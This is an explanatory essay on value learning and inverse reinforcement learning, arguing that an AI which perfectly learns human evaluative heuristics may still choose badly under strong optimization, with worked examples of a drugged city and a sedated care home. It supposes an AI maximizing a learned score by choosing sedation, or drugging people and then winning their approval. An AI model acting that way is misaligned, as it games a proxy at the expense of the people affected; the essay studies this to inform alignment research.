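# Human evaluative heuristics under strong optimization: why learning them correctly may not be enough

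## Learning how people evaluate outcomes from what they do

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a system infers what people care about from evidence, chiefly their behaviour, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote down. It is appealing because such goals are hard to write. Nobody has a formula for a well-run city, and even "clean the table" is awkward to express as a number for a robot to maximize. But people leave an enormous record of their choices, and a system that could infer their standards from that record would have a goal to pursue.

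Suppose an AI learns without error how people judge outcomes, then searches far more widely than a person could for outcomes that score highly by those standards. People judge by rules of thumb, which work well enough in the situations they know. A very wide search may find outcomes that people would misjudge using these rules, and an AI that had copied the rules perfectly would misjudge them too. Whether this argument holds depends partly on what it would mean to learn someone's standards perfectly, and so on how the learning works.

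### From choices to scores

The best-known technique for inferring how people evaluate outcomes from their behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing. IRL starts with behaviour and infers a reward function, the scoring rule that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and notes that economists had been using a mathematically very similar method since the 1980s to estimate people's preferences from their choices.

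Behaviour does not turn into scores by itself. Between the two stands a model of how people choose, and the researcher has to supply it. Take a woman who eats lunch at one of two cafés, a busy one and a quiet one, and who goes to the busy one on 88 days out of 100. The usual model, called noisy or Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people pick better options more often, but not always. The probability that she picks option a is proportional to exp(β·R(a)), where R(a) is the option's score and β expresses how reliably she goes for the higher score. Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

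β × [R(busy) − R(quiet)] = ln(88/12) ≈ 2.

If β is 1, the busy café scores 2 points more than the quiet one. If β is 0.5, the gap is 4. If β is −1, which assumes that she tends to pick what she likes less, the quiet café scores 2 points more. All three versions use the same data and predict her lunches equally well. We can also infer only the difference between the scores, because adding 100 to both would not change her behaviour.

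In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues applied the technique at scale to learn what travellers look for in a route, and improved route quality by 16–24%. According to Rawat and Rust, the model had 360 million parameters and learned from 110 million trips. Large language models get some of their ability to follow instructions from a related method, learning from people's stated preferences between answers.

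Choices that unfold over time add another ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe a family of reward functions that imply identical behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. A self-driving car with a reward function learned in the city might therefore drive well there and badly in the countryside. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can identify their reward function up to an added constant, but this assumes that the person chooses in the way the model describes.

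People often act on mistaken beliefs or put off things they care about, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can misjudge what they want if its model of them ignores this. In an essay on this problem, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes she knew it was closed will conclude that she wanted something else, perhaps a walk. They also ran IRL on a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days of watching her relax, a model that treated her as rational apart from random noise was very confident that she did not care about the task. Given the same evidence, a model that allowed for a bias towards the present never became confident of that.

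### Rules of thumb, and what a search does with them

The woman prefers the busy café because she can't taste every dish on both menus before she sits down, but she can see from the pavement that the café is full, and full cafés usually have decent food. Her rule of thumb is an example of an evaluative heuristic, which is a way of judging how good an outcome is from cues that usually accompany good outcomes.

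People need such rules because they cannot work out the true value of every outcome. To find the true value of a position, a chess player would have to follow every line of play to the end of the game, so she counts the pieces and looks at the safety of her king instead. Rawat and Rust argue that since programs can now beat every human player at chess and Go, people are evidently not perfect optimizers, and it may be better to model them as boundedly rational. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people with limited time, information and ability to calculate look for something good enough instead of the best.

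A more ambitious version of the idea holds that many apparent biases are good trade-offs. Thinking takes time and effort, and a rule that looks foolish in the laboratory may have been the best a brain could manage in the environments where the rule developed. In their 2018 conference paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong doubt that anyone can use this proposal to recover what people want. It looks extremely difficult in practice, and it would require human goals to roughly match what evolution selected for, which they do not. This objection doesn't affect the more modest claim that a heuristic can succeed because of the setting in which people acquired it, since that claim doesn't depend on what evolution selected for.

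An optimizer here is any process that searches through options and selects among them by score. Optimization pressure is how strongly the process selects for a high score. The simplest case is best-of-n, which draws n options at random, scores them all, and keeps the top one. If the draws are independent and there are no ties, the winner ranks on average above a fraction n/(n + 1) of all possible options. That is half of them for n = 1, where there is no selection, 90% for n = 9, and 99.9% for n = 999.

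The woman choosing between two cafés exerts very little optimization pressure. A system that could compare a million possible lunches by her standards would be working at the far upper end of her scale, among options so rare that she may never have judged one. The system selects for the score, so the quality of the lunch improves only as far as the score tracks it.

### Which parts of behaviour are mistakes

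Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used a thought experiment to argue that IRL would be hard even with unlimited data and computing power. In it, we have all the computing power we want and a complete lookup table of a person's behaviour, which gives what she would do next after any sequence of observations she might make. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and thought it was still wide open.

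The table already contains everything there is to know about her behaviour, including her mistakes. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one, but here a perfectly accurate model just does what she would have done, walking to the closed café and putting off the paper. To do better than she does, an AI must discard some of her behaviour as error and keep the rest as a guide to her aims, and making the model more accurate doesn't help it tell the two apart. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He grants that a crude error model is enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

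Mindermann and Armstrong formalised this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her rationality and biases. Her behaviour is p(R). Even an observer who knows that behaviour completely cannot infer the pair from it alone, because for any reward function there is some planner that produces exactly the same behaviour. The woman at the locked door is again an example. She may be perfectly rational and want to stand at locked doors, perfectly perverse and want above all to avoid it, or want nothing and act from habit. All three explanations fit everything she has done and ever will do, so watching her in more environments cannot help to distinguish them.

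Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring the simplest, and the paper's more surprising claim is that this fails too. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Once the behaviour itself is given, each of the three absurd readings adds only a line or two to the program. A sensible reading has to specify how strong every bias is and where it operates. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, shifts what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible reading would have to account for that difference. Mindermann and Armstrong argue informally that sensible readings are more complex, and they label this a conjecture. They establish more firmly that reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour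 the same and barely changes the complexity, at least in any reasonable programming language, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Breaking the tie requires what the paper calls a normative assumption, a claim about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as a mistake, that no observation of their behaviour could establish. When Armstrong gave an informal version of the argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, one reader replied that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. On any ordinary view of people, that rules out the perverse reading, and other common-sense assumptions would rule out many more. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurdity is easy to exclude, but said that there were a vast number of them and that nobody had spelled out the common-sense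 assumptions in enough detail to make IRL work, which he said he wanted to do.

The theorem proves that some assumptions are necessary however much we observe, but this is no evidence that they are hard to find. People work out what others want every day, presumably by using assumptions they share.

The assumptions also don't have to be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in the model of the person affect the inferred reward. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model produces a huge error in the reward, but their construction has the person deviate from the model at precisely the actions in the data, and biases don't usually work that way. Under a smoothness condition (roughly, making chocolate more rewarding never makes a chocolate-lover choose vanilla), the expected squared error in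 the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model of the person brings a guarantee of better inference. They found the same pattern in experiments with simulated biases and with human data. However, the theorem assumes that the data single out one reward function, so it doesn't solve Mindermann and Armstrong's problem.

### Faithful recovery

The woman can miss a good lunch because she makes a mistake in acting on her opinion of a café, or because the opinion itself is wrong. When she walked to the closed café, her opinion of it hadn't changed, but she was wrong about its opening hours. Suppose that on another day she picks a café because it is full, and the crowd turns out to be a coach party with nowhere else to go. She has no trouble acting on her choice this time, but her opinion of the café was wrong.

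H(x) is a person's evaluation of an outcome x using their own heuristics, and Ĥ(x) is the evaluation given by the AI's learned model of those heuristics, its recovered criteria. Recovery is faithful when Ĥ(x) = H(x) for every outcome x. An AI that has achieved this is not misled by the opening hours and knows what the woman was after, but it has also inherited her trust in full rooms, because that trust is part of how she judges. In this respect, faithful recovery is less than Christiano asked for, since he wanted to find what a person wants and not merely how she rates things.

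Present methods still fall far short of faithful recovery, which requires a correct score for every outcome, including those nobody has ever chosen or encountered. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues take it as established that IRL cannot recover a reward function exactly. They study a harder case, in which people are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They assume only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice approaches zero over time. An observer can then learn which option is best, but no algorithm is guaranteed to learn the scores of the others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that when people do not choose as the model assumes, the method still returns a well-defined reward function,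 but that function may not be theirs. Human rationality is bounded, yet according to Rawat and Rust, there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational people.

So faithful recovery is an assumption made for the sake of argument. Its use is to separate two errors that otherwise arrive together. Let V(x) be the outcome's worth, the standard against which a person's verdict can be mistaken. (What that standard is remains disputed.) If all three quantities are on one scale, then for any outcome

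Ĥ − V = (Ĥ − H) + (H − V).

The first bracket is learning error, the gap between the AI's model and the person's verdict. The second is heuristic error, the gap between the person's verdict and the outcome's worth. Suppose the woman would give the café with the coach party 8 out of 10, the AI's model of her predicts 7, and the lunch is worth 5. The total error is 2, the sum of a learning error of −1 and a heuristic error of 3. If the AI then studies her until its model is perfect, its score for the café rises to 8 and the total error rises to 3, because the learning error no longer cancels part of her heuristic error.

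That will not happen with every outcome, and better learning should generally help. But it affects only the first bracket. More data and a more accurate psychological model can bring Ĥ arbitrarily close to H without changing H − V. If the first bracket is zero for every outcome, the remaining question is how large the second can become when an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest.

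## What makes a person's own verdict mistaken

In 2018 Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, suggested that people's values may share a weakness with image classifiers. An engineer can often make a classifier confidently mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice, which produces what researchers call an adversarial example. Dai saw no reason to think that human value functions (whatever in people judges situations good or bad) are free of such cases, and an AI that sincerely tried to find out what people most want might in effect search for them. It might come up with options that part of our motivation can't resist, like stronger versions of today's video games and social media, or with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

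Dai had assumed that people have something like software bugs, which show up in rare edge cases. The comparison with classifiers made him gloomier. He came to think that people probably judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of situations and judge badly everywhere around it. In the discussion under a second post that year, he gave the example of a game on a very powerful computer that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. He asked whether the player may shut it down, and whether it matters if the player saves the game first but never means to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies elsewhere. Dai doubted that gut feelings formed on a narrow range of cases could answer this. Leaving the game running isn't a safe choice either, since it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

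One reader of the first post asked what it could mean for values to have adversarial examples. When a classifier calls a dog an ostrich, we can look at the picture and see a dog. But if a person's values rank one outcome above another, what would make the ranking wrong? The reader argued that a person's values are the ground truth, so they can't be misaligned with themselves. They might fail to match an objective morality, if there is one, but then the AI should follow that morality and not anybody's values. The reader granted that his own values might be inconsistent and changing, but thought these were different problems.

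If he is right, V equals H by definition, heuristic error is zero for every outcome, and an AI with faithful recovery has nothing left to get wrong. This problem didn't arise in the coach party example, because the woman could test her verdict by eating the lunch. What could she test it against if she were judging a whole way of life?

Dai's first answer was an intuition that our values behave more or less randomly outside the small region where they make sense, and that it doesn't seem right to treat random behaviour as what someone really wants. The reader replied that he would expect to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, which isn't random. Dai then suggested that values apply to our mental models of a situation and not to the situation itself, so evaluation fails when the situation is too strange to model. He added that many ineffective charities might be adversarial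 examples for the part of the mind that estimates how much good we are doing. That is plausible, but a donor who overestimates how much a charity helps has made a mistake of fact, and the ground-truth objection allows for mistakes of fact.

It is harder to say whether a person's verdict is mistaken when no facts are hidden from her. Suppose a drug makes people permanently and sincerely content. The woman from the cafés judges how people are doing largely by whether they are sincerely content, a rule that has served her well. She knows all about the drug, and by her rule a city where everyone takes it scores higher than any city ever has. Many people would be repelled by such a city. She isn't, or not enough to change the score.

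### What she would say on reflection

A person may have more than one verdict. Suppose V is the rating she would give after thinking the matter over, with the relevant facts and without pressure from anyone. Heuristic error is then the gap between her first verdict and her considered one, and defining it requires no moral standard from outside. *Do normative standards advance our understanding of moral judgment?* (2005), a reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's article *Moral Heuristics* (2005), points in a similar direction. It proposes "subjective rationality" as the standard for moral judgements, in place of a framework of moral error.

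A standard can depend on a person's attitudes without agreeing with every verdict she gives. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) shows this with a simple form of constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral stances. In the paper's example, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but reflection under full information would eliminate this belief because of certain facts about how it evolved. Her belief is false by a standard built from her own attitudes. The ground-truth objection does not account for this possibility because it equates the claim that her values set the standard with the claim that her verdict is the standard.

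The drug makes it unclear which of the woman's reflections should count. Before taking it, she might think about the city for a week and decide that she doesn't want to live there, perhaps because nobody in it would miss a dead friend. After taking it, she would presumably still approve of the city however long she reflected. It seems natural to trust her earlier judgement because the drug hasn't tampered with it, but at that point she has never felt what she is judging.

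Dai proposed that an AI could take its final goal from idealized humans who reflect under good conditions, for example emulated brains living with companions in a familiar and supportive virtual environment where nobody could manipulate them. One reader said that he would often trust real people in a situation over idealized ones reasoning about it from afar. Another replied that the idealized person can choose to have any experience that she thinks would improve her views. That seems a good reply for most experiences, but it fails for a drug with permanent effects, because if she tries it she can't come back to compare, and if she doesn't she lacks the evidence that trying it would give.

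Reflection can also make judgement worse. A reader of Dai's second post thought that instincts were the real safety check: a grand theory of society may tell someone that killing a class of people will bring a golden age, and his gut tells him that this is wrong. Dai came to think that intuition and reasoning should check each other. (How well explicit reasoning copes with new cases is a further question.)

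Another of Dai's readers argued that if nobody could ever recognize an adversarial example for human values, the problem is hopeless. If people can recognize them, the reader continued, then the examples never scored well under their complete values, and an AI that models people accurately will recognize them too. But faithful recovery alone would lead the AI to give the drugged city the same top score the woman gave it. To recognize the mistake as she can, the AI would also need to model how she reconsiders and act on the result.

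If V is the considered verdict, the argument still fully holds as a warning against maximizing H. Value learning may still work, but it should aim at V instead. Behaviour is a poor guide to V, since people make most of their choices without much reflection.

### What the rule stands in for

Psychologists often describe a heuristic as answering an easier question in place of a hard one, as the woman did when she judged the food by the crowd. On this account, V is the answer to the hard question, and her verdict is wrong wherever the easier question has a different answer.

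Moral rules may work in the same way. The rule against lying serves people well until a lie would save someone's life. In *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, a response to critics of his earlier article, Sunstein (2005) argues that such rules are pervasive and produce moral errors, and that people can recognize these errors without adopting any contentious moral view. He is surely right about the life-saving lie, since almost everyone who thinks about the case agrees that following the rule would be a mistake.

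The drug case is harder to judge because it depends on why contentment matters. If contentment is a sign of health, friendship and worthwhile work, then the woman's rule fails in the drugged city just as it failed with the coach party. But a hedonist, who holds that feeling good is all that makes a life go well, will say that contentment is itself what matters, so the drug provides exactly what the rule was meant to find. The history of the rule doesn't settle the matter either. Contentment may have evolved because it helped our ancestors to reproduce, but hardly anyone would object to the drug on the ground that it lowers the birth rate.

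Several of Sunstein's critics raised this problem. Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, objected that Sunstein had a theory of performance errors but no theory of moral competence, and it is hard to say where a rule goes wrong without saying what a correct judgment would be. *Cognitivism, controversy, and moral heuristics* (2005) adds that his supposedly neutral account rests on a controversial view of the nature of morality, and that people who don't judge acts solely by their consequences may deny that his examples are mistakes at all. Some rules also may not be stand-ins for some other goal. According to *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005), people deliberately maintain certain rules even if these began as automatic emotional reactions. A person who refuses to drug a city because she thinks people ought to run their own lives need not be using this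 rule as a rough guide to how well they will feel.

Which judgement counts as the heuristic is also open to dispute. Utilitarians have long described ordinary morality as a set of rules of thumb for maximizing welfare. Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, uses the role of heuristics to weaken the common complaint that utilitarianism clashes with our intuitions. Opponents can reply that utilitarianism is itself the rule of thumb, with results that are usually good and sometimes terrible. In the drug case, a hedonist utilitarian could say that the woman has judged correctly and that everyone who recoils is misapplying a rule about ordinary intoxicants. Singer also concludes that we shouldn't test moral theories by reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. If he is right, a person's considered verdict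 is open to the same doubt, at least where reflection means balancing one intuition against another.

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene offers a way to decide which moral judgements to trust. *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014) compares automatic and deliberate moral thinking to a camera's automatic settings and manual mode. It argues that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) sets out the argument, which starts from the premise that we should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic emotion when we face unfamiliar problems. The argument then cites brain research linking consequentialist judgements to the reasoning system and deontological judgements, which are based on duties and rules, to the emotional one. It concludes that we should trust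 consequentialist judgements more on such problems.

Later psychology has made the division less tidy. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* describes how researchers came to reject a sharp split between cognition and emotion. Dale questions the notion of unfamiliarity, and the drug shows why it is hard to apply. The chemistry is new, but people have long known that a substance can make someone feel better than her circumstances warrant, so it is unclear whether the problem counts as familiar. Anyone who says that heuristics fail outside "ordinary outcomes" has to explain in a similar way which outcomes are ordinary. It helps to define them as the outcomes on which people formed and checked the rule, which would include temporary intoxication but not the lifelong intoxication of a whole city.

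If our evaluations are instead meant to track moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, evolutionary debunking arguments threaten much more than one rule. Dale and Saad explain these arguments with an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. According to a debunking argument, natural selection is like the pill. It shaped our values without tracking moral truth, so our values are unjustified. Some versions apply only to particular values, such as retribution or the preference for our own species. Global versions apply to all of morality, and Dale and Saad think these are arguably the least plausible. They call the standing of debunking arguments in general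 extremely controversial.

The pill example also helps with the drugged city, though Dale and Saad don't apply it there. Contentment is normally evidence that a life is going well, because it tends to fade when things go badly. The drug keeps people content whatever happens to them, so the woman can no longer infer anything from their contentment about the rest of their lives. That undermines her reason for the high score without showing that the score is too high. All debunking has this limit, which is awkward for an argument about heuristic error because showing that H has lost its warrant doesn't establish what V is.

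A global version that succeeded would make our verdicts on ordinary outcomes as worthless as our verdicts on extreme ones. Dale and Saad observe that if our values are deeply and irremediably mistaken, we couldn't even make a reasonable guess at the right values, and aligning an AI with them becomes intractable. The argument about wide searches needs heuristics that are good in one range and bad in another. If V is what the rule stands in for, the argument therefore works best where people agree on the target, as with lunch or a lie that saves a life. In the drug example, it is only as strong as the case against hedonism.

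### Rules that stop agreeing

Perhaps the woman's contentment rule is one of several rules she has never had to choose between, rather than a stand-in for something else. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018) develops this idea from research on happiness. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries do when people report how much positive emotion they feel. Australia does very well on a measure of depression, and African countries lead when people are asked how meaningful their lives are. Happiness still isn't an empty concept, because everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

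He imagines a child who learns the word "happy" from cases like these. Her parents tell her that the millionaire must be happy and the prisoner sad, until she can use the word herself. The examples don't determine whether "happy" refers to satisfaction with life or to positive emotion. But if she is asked whether a satisfied Finn with few strong pleasures is happier than a cheerful Costa Rican who rates her life lower, she will have an opinion, probably because of some accident in how she learned the word. Another child may have the opposite opinion. If the two agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness, they may never discover that they mean different things by it.

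A small calculation shows how a search affects such people. Suppose Ann and Ben both score lives out of 10 on contentment and out of 10 on engagement with the world. Ann gives contentment a weight of 0.7 and engagement 0.3, and Ben does the reverse.

| Life | Contentment | Engagement | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Good | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Drugged | 10 | 1 | 7.3 | 3.7 |

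Ann and Ben rank the ordinary lives the same way. But an AI that has learned Ann's criteria perfectly will choose the drug over the good life, while one that has learned Ben's perfectly will put the drug barely above the poor life. If Ann's weights depend on which examples she happened to meet as a child, it is hard to believe that they should determine what happens to a city.

Alexander thinks that moral theories diverge more sharply than this. They all tell us to give to charity and not to steal from the poor, because they all have to fit the same familiar cases. He compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then end up on opposite sides of the map. This makes him doubt his own title, because people with the strongest grip still have strong arms, whereas a universe of nervous tissue in constant euphoria, which one theory might rank first,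 is an abomination to a religious believer rather than second best. The same conflict arises within a single person, who wanted to follow all the theories at once but finds the extreme outcome of each one repugnant.

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated everywhere, because the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity. Plenty of people find meaning in things they also enjoy, but Alexander's own survey results suggest a milder version of the objection. The measures already give conflicting results for Finland and Costa Rica, so people's criteria can conflict even without exotic outcomes.

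If this account is right, the argument still has practical force, but the word "mistaken" no longer applies, because there is no hidden worth for the AI to miss. The AI has settled an old ambiguity in one way and applied it to cases where the choice matters enormously, and the result is bad by the person's other standards. Alexander says that only ethical subjectivists like himself need to worry about this. Someone who thinks there is an independent fact about what is ethical should simply do what is ethical.

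### No fact of the matter

Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, goes further and tries to do without V. His series of posts, *Reducing Goodhart*, starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone aims at it. In his example, trainers rewarded dolphins with fish for each piece of trash they removed from a pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard trash and rip it up so that they could deliver more pieces. We call this a failure because we are sure that the trainers wanted a clean pool. Steiner objects that people apply the same law to human values in general, as though everyone had a set of "True Values" that an AI's model could fail to match, just as the reward for each piece failed to match the goal of a clean pool.

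Steiner replaces these with competent preferences. A preference is competent if treating a person as having it helps predict what she does across a wide range of contexts. Someone's stated preference for two bananas over one is competent if he reliably acts on it, but not if his answer changes with the wording of the question or the order in which he hears the arguments. Steiner compares such preferences to the ideal gas law, which is useful within its range but isn't fundamental physics. Competent preferences can conflict, as when someone wants both bacon and a slim figure, but on some matters they all favor the same outcome. For example, no sensible model of the trainers would have them wanting a pool full of shredded trash.

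Many people's answers about the drug would probably shift with the description ("a cure for misery", "a city of addicts"), in which case they have no competent preference about it either way. Neither the woman's top score nor her neighbour's horror is then a mistake. Heuristic error in the drugged city is undefined rather than large, because there is no V to subtract from the score.

An AI can seemingly still be aligned or misaligned with people even if there is no fact about what they want overall, because people can have firm wishes about many things without having a complete ranking of possible worlds. The trainers' wishes about the pool, for example, were clear enough for the dolphins to frustrate them.

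Steiner still thinks that steering the world towards the drugged city would be bad, but competent preferences can't explain why, since by assumption nobody has one against it. In *Goodhart*, the last post of the series, he concedes that they don't easily capture what seems wrong in such cases. He turns instead to meta-preferences, our preferences about how others should interpret us and settle conflicts among our wishes. Someone who likes both dancing and sugar doesn't want an AI to conclude that she should stay at home eating sugar for ever. She may also not want it to act on whichever model of her gives an enormous score in situations where the other models make no sense. Steiner thinks the whole notion of human preferences breaks down in those situations, and he denies that they contain some indescribable paradise.

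This rescues a version of the argument only if people have such meta-preferences, and some may not. Someone who was happy to let technology change her descendants' values in any direction would have no complaint. A reader also pointed out to Steiner that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if we want AIs to invent new technologies.

### If none of these persuades

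A reader may reject all four accounts and hold that a person's verdict is correct because it is her own. The argument then fails for him, at least as a claim about error. He should conclude that learning a person's criteria correctly is enough, and that if the woman's criteria rank the drugged city first, the AI should build it.

He still has to say which verdict is hers. If she gives the drug 9 when someone calls it a cure and 2 when someone calls it an addiction, then H(x) has no single value, and an AI can't recover it faithfully until somebody chooses between the two. The drug also changes how she judges, so an AI that serves whatever verdict she holds at the time could give her the drug first and get her approval afterwards. To forbid this, he needs a reason to prefer her earlier verdict, just as he needs one to choose between her answers to the two descriptions. Any such reason begins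 to look like a standard by which some of her verdicts are wrong.

A reader who is undecided about what makes a life go well can still doubt that a record score for an unprecedented outcome is good evidence of its worth. The mathematical argument doesn't require a particular V, only a standard that the person would accept as a correction to her own verdict and that her heuristics follow well on ordinary outcomes. Her considered verdict is the least demanding candidate because it requires no moral truths beyond her own attitudes, though she would have to reach it before doing anything as irreversible as taking the drug.

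## The argument from ordinary accuracy to extreme failure

The argument that correct learning may not be enough begins with how well people judge familiar things. As before, H(x) is a person's own verdict on an outcome x, and V(x) is the outcome's worth by a standard she would accept as correcting her verdict. The argument has four premises.

1. H tracks V on ordinary outcomes, because people formed H on those outcomes.
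2. Nothing made H track V anywhere else.
3. A strong optimizer selects by H, and does so over a far larger range of outcomes than people have ever judged.
4. Among the outcomes with the very highest H, those with H well above V are over-represented.

If all four hold, the outcome that the optimizer chooses is probably much worse than H suggests.

Premise 1 is plausible because people tend to drop a rule that keeps failing, so a rule that has survived long use is probably a decent guide to the cases they used it on. Premise 2 claims only that the corrections which kept H accurate on familiar outcomes did not extend to unfamiliar ones. H may still be accurate on unfamiliar outcomes, but there must then be some other reason, perhaps that the rule happens to capture what makes outcomes good in the first place.

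### A care home

Consider an invented care home whose manager judges each way of running it by how content the residents say they are. On the whole this is a sensible rule. People who are lonely, hungry or in pain usually say so, and a manager who hears that everyone is content has normally done something right. Suppose she could follow any of four plans, with these made-up numbers:

| Plan | H | V | Share of past practice |
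|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 5 | 5 | 0.900 |
| Attentive care | 8 | 8 | 0.099 |
| Heavy sedation | 10 | −100 | 0.001 |
| A new therapy | 9 | 9 | 0 |

H is the residents' average answer out of 10. V is in the same units but can fall far below zero, since a plan can do more harm than any questionnaire answer can express. The last column shows how often homes of this kind have followed each plan.

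Heavily sedated residents say they are content whenever a nurse asks, but they also sleep through most of the day, fall when they try to stand, and no longer recognize their children. A hedonist can't easily say that nothing has gone wrong here, because people who feel almost nothing are not feeling good. He could say it about the city where a drug kept everyone content.

An AI that maximizes H chooses sedation, because 10 is more than 9. It passes over the new therapy, which is the best plan available.

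The manager's rule looks excellent on past practice, where H averages 5.30, V averages 5.19, and the two are equal in 999 cases out of 1,000. But it can fail badly when she uses it to search through many plans. If she draws n plans at random from past practice and takes the one with the highest H, her chance of choosing sedation is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With ten draws, the chance is 1% and the average worth of her choice rises from 5.2 to 5.9, so a little selection helps the residents. With a thousand draws, the chance is 63% and the average worth is about −60.

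An outcome falls outside the ordinary ones if it is too rare for anyone to have corrected the rule because of it. It can still have happened before, as sedation has in homes. It also need not be bad, since the therapy has never happened and is better than everything that has.

The example also shows a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. Sedation is 0.1% of past practice but 1% of the past cases that score 8 or more, so it is ten times over-represented among the high scores. Even so, someone who picked at random from those cases (roughly what an agent called a quantilizer does) would almost certainly get attentive care. Sedation is the likely result only at a score of 10. The conclusion follows only if misjudged outcomes are most of what the optimizer finds at the top, not just more common there than elsewhere.

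Even then, the conclusion does not predict a catastrophe. If the sedation were mild enough to be worth 6, it would still be much worse than its score of 10, but better than routine care, and the residents would have gained from the AI's choice. Because the figure of −100 is stipulated, it shows only that the premises are compatible with a disaster. Showing that one is likely requires a further argument.

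### What better learning leaves alone

The premises concern the person's heuristics, the worth of outcomes and the extent of the search, and none mentions the AI's model of her. An AI that recovers her heuristics faithfully searches by her criteria, so premise 3 describes it exactly. As in the café example, a learning error can by chance offset a heuristic error. An AI that wrongly thought the manager would score sedation at 7 would choose the new therapy.

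Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make the same point in passing in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on. They ask whether we can trust a system's prior, the probabilities it starts with, to foresee the flaws in a proposal that a strong search has tuned to look good to that same prior. They think we certainly couldn't trust a human's judgement under such conditions, which suggests to them that the problem will remain "even if a system's judgments about values perfectly reflect a human's".

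They don't develop the remark, and it depends on the claim about human judgement, which they treat as obvious. But it shows that people who study these failures don't attribute them to poor learning.

*Goodhart's Curse*, an article about AI alignment on the explanatory website Arbital, draws a distinction much like the one between learning error and heuristic error. More learning brings an AI's estimate closer to the formal target its programmers gave it, but doesn't help where the target itself overrates an outcome.

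### Disappointment and collapse

Selecting on an imperfect measure often does no worse than disappoint. To see when it does more damage, it helps to separate the mechanisms that people lump together as Goodhart's law, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, do. They describe four, of which two require nothing except selection. (The others are causal Goodhart, in which someone's intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, and adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent with different goals exploits the measure.)

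In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so anyone who selects for a high measure selects partly for the goal and partly for the noise. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, so the team will be better than one picked at random. But if the coach expects the general trend to hold as strongly for the players he selected, he will predictably be disappointed. This effect is also known as the optimizer's curse. The option that looks best tends to be one whose value somebody overestimated. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

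The coach could protect himself from disappointment by lowering his expectations. A Bayesian estimate does this systematically by pulling extreme readings towards typical values. This may not change whom he drafts, because height is still his only evidence.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into states where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the relation may be the same everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version that is accurate only in the range they have seen. Suppose a nurse looks in on a resident x times a day, and the worth of her visits is x − x²/100, because each visit helps a little and also interrupts. Someone who has never seen more than five visits a day could use the rule "worth equals x" and be off by at most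 0.25. A maximizer that arranges 200 visits a day scores 200 by this rule, but the true worth is −200.

The other way is a change in regime, where the relation itself differs from one region to another. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, and no number of readings on calmer days would reveal this. Similarly, the residents' answers depend on how their lives are going while they are alert, but on the drug when they are sedated, even though the question and the scale are the same.

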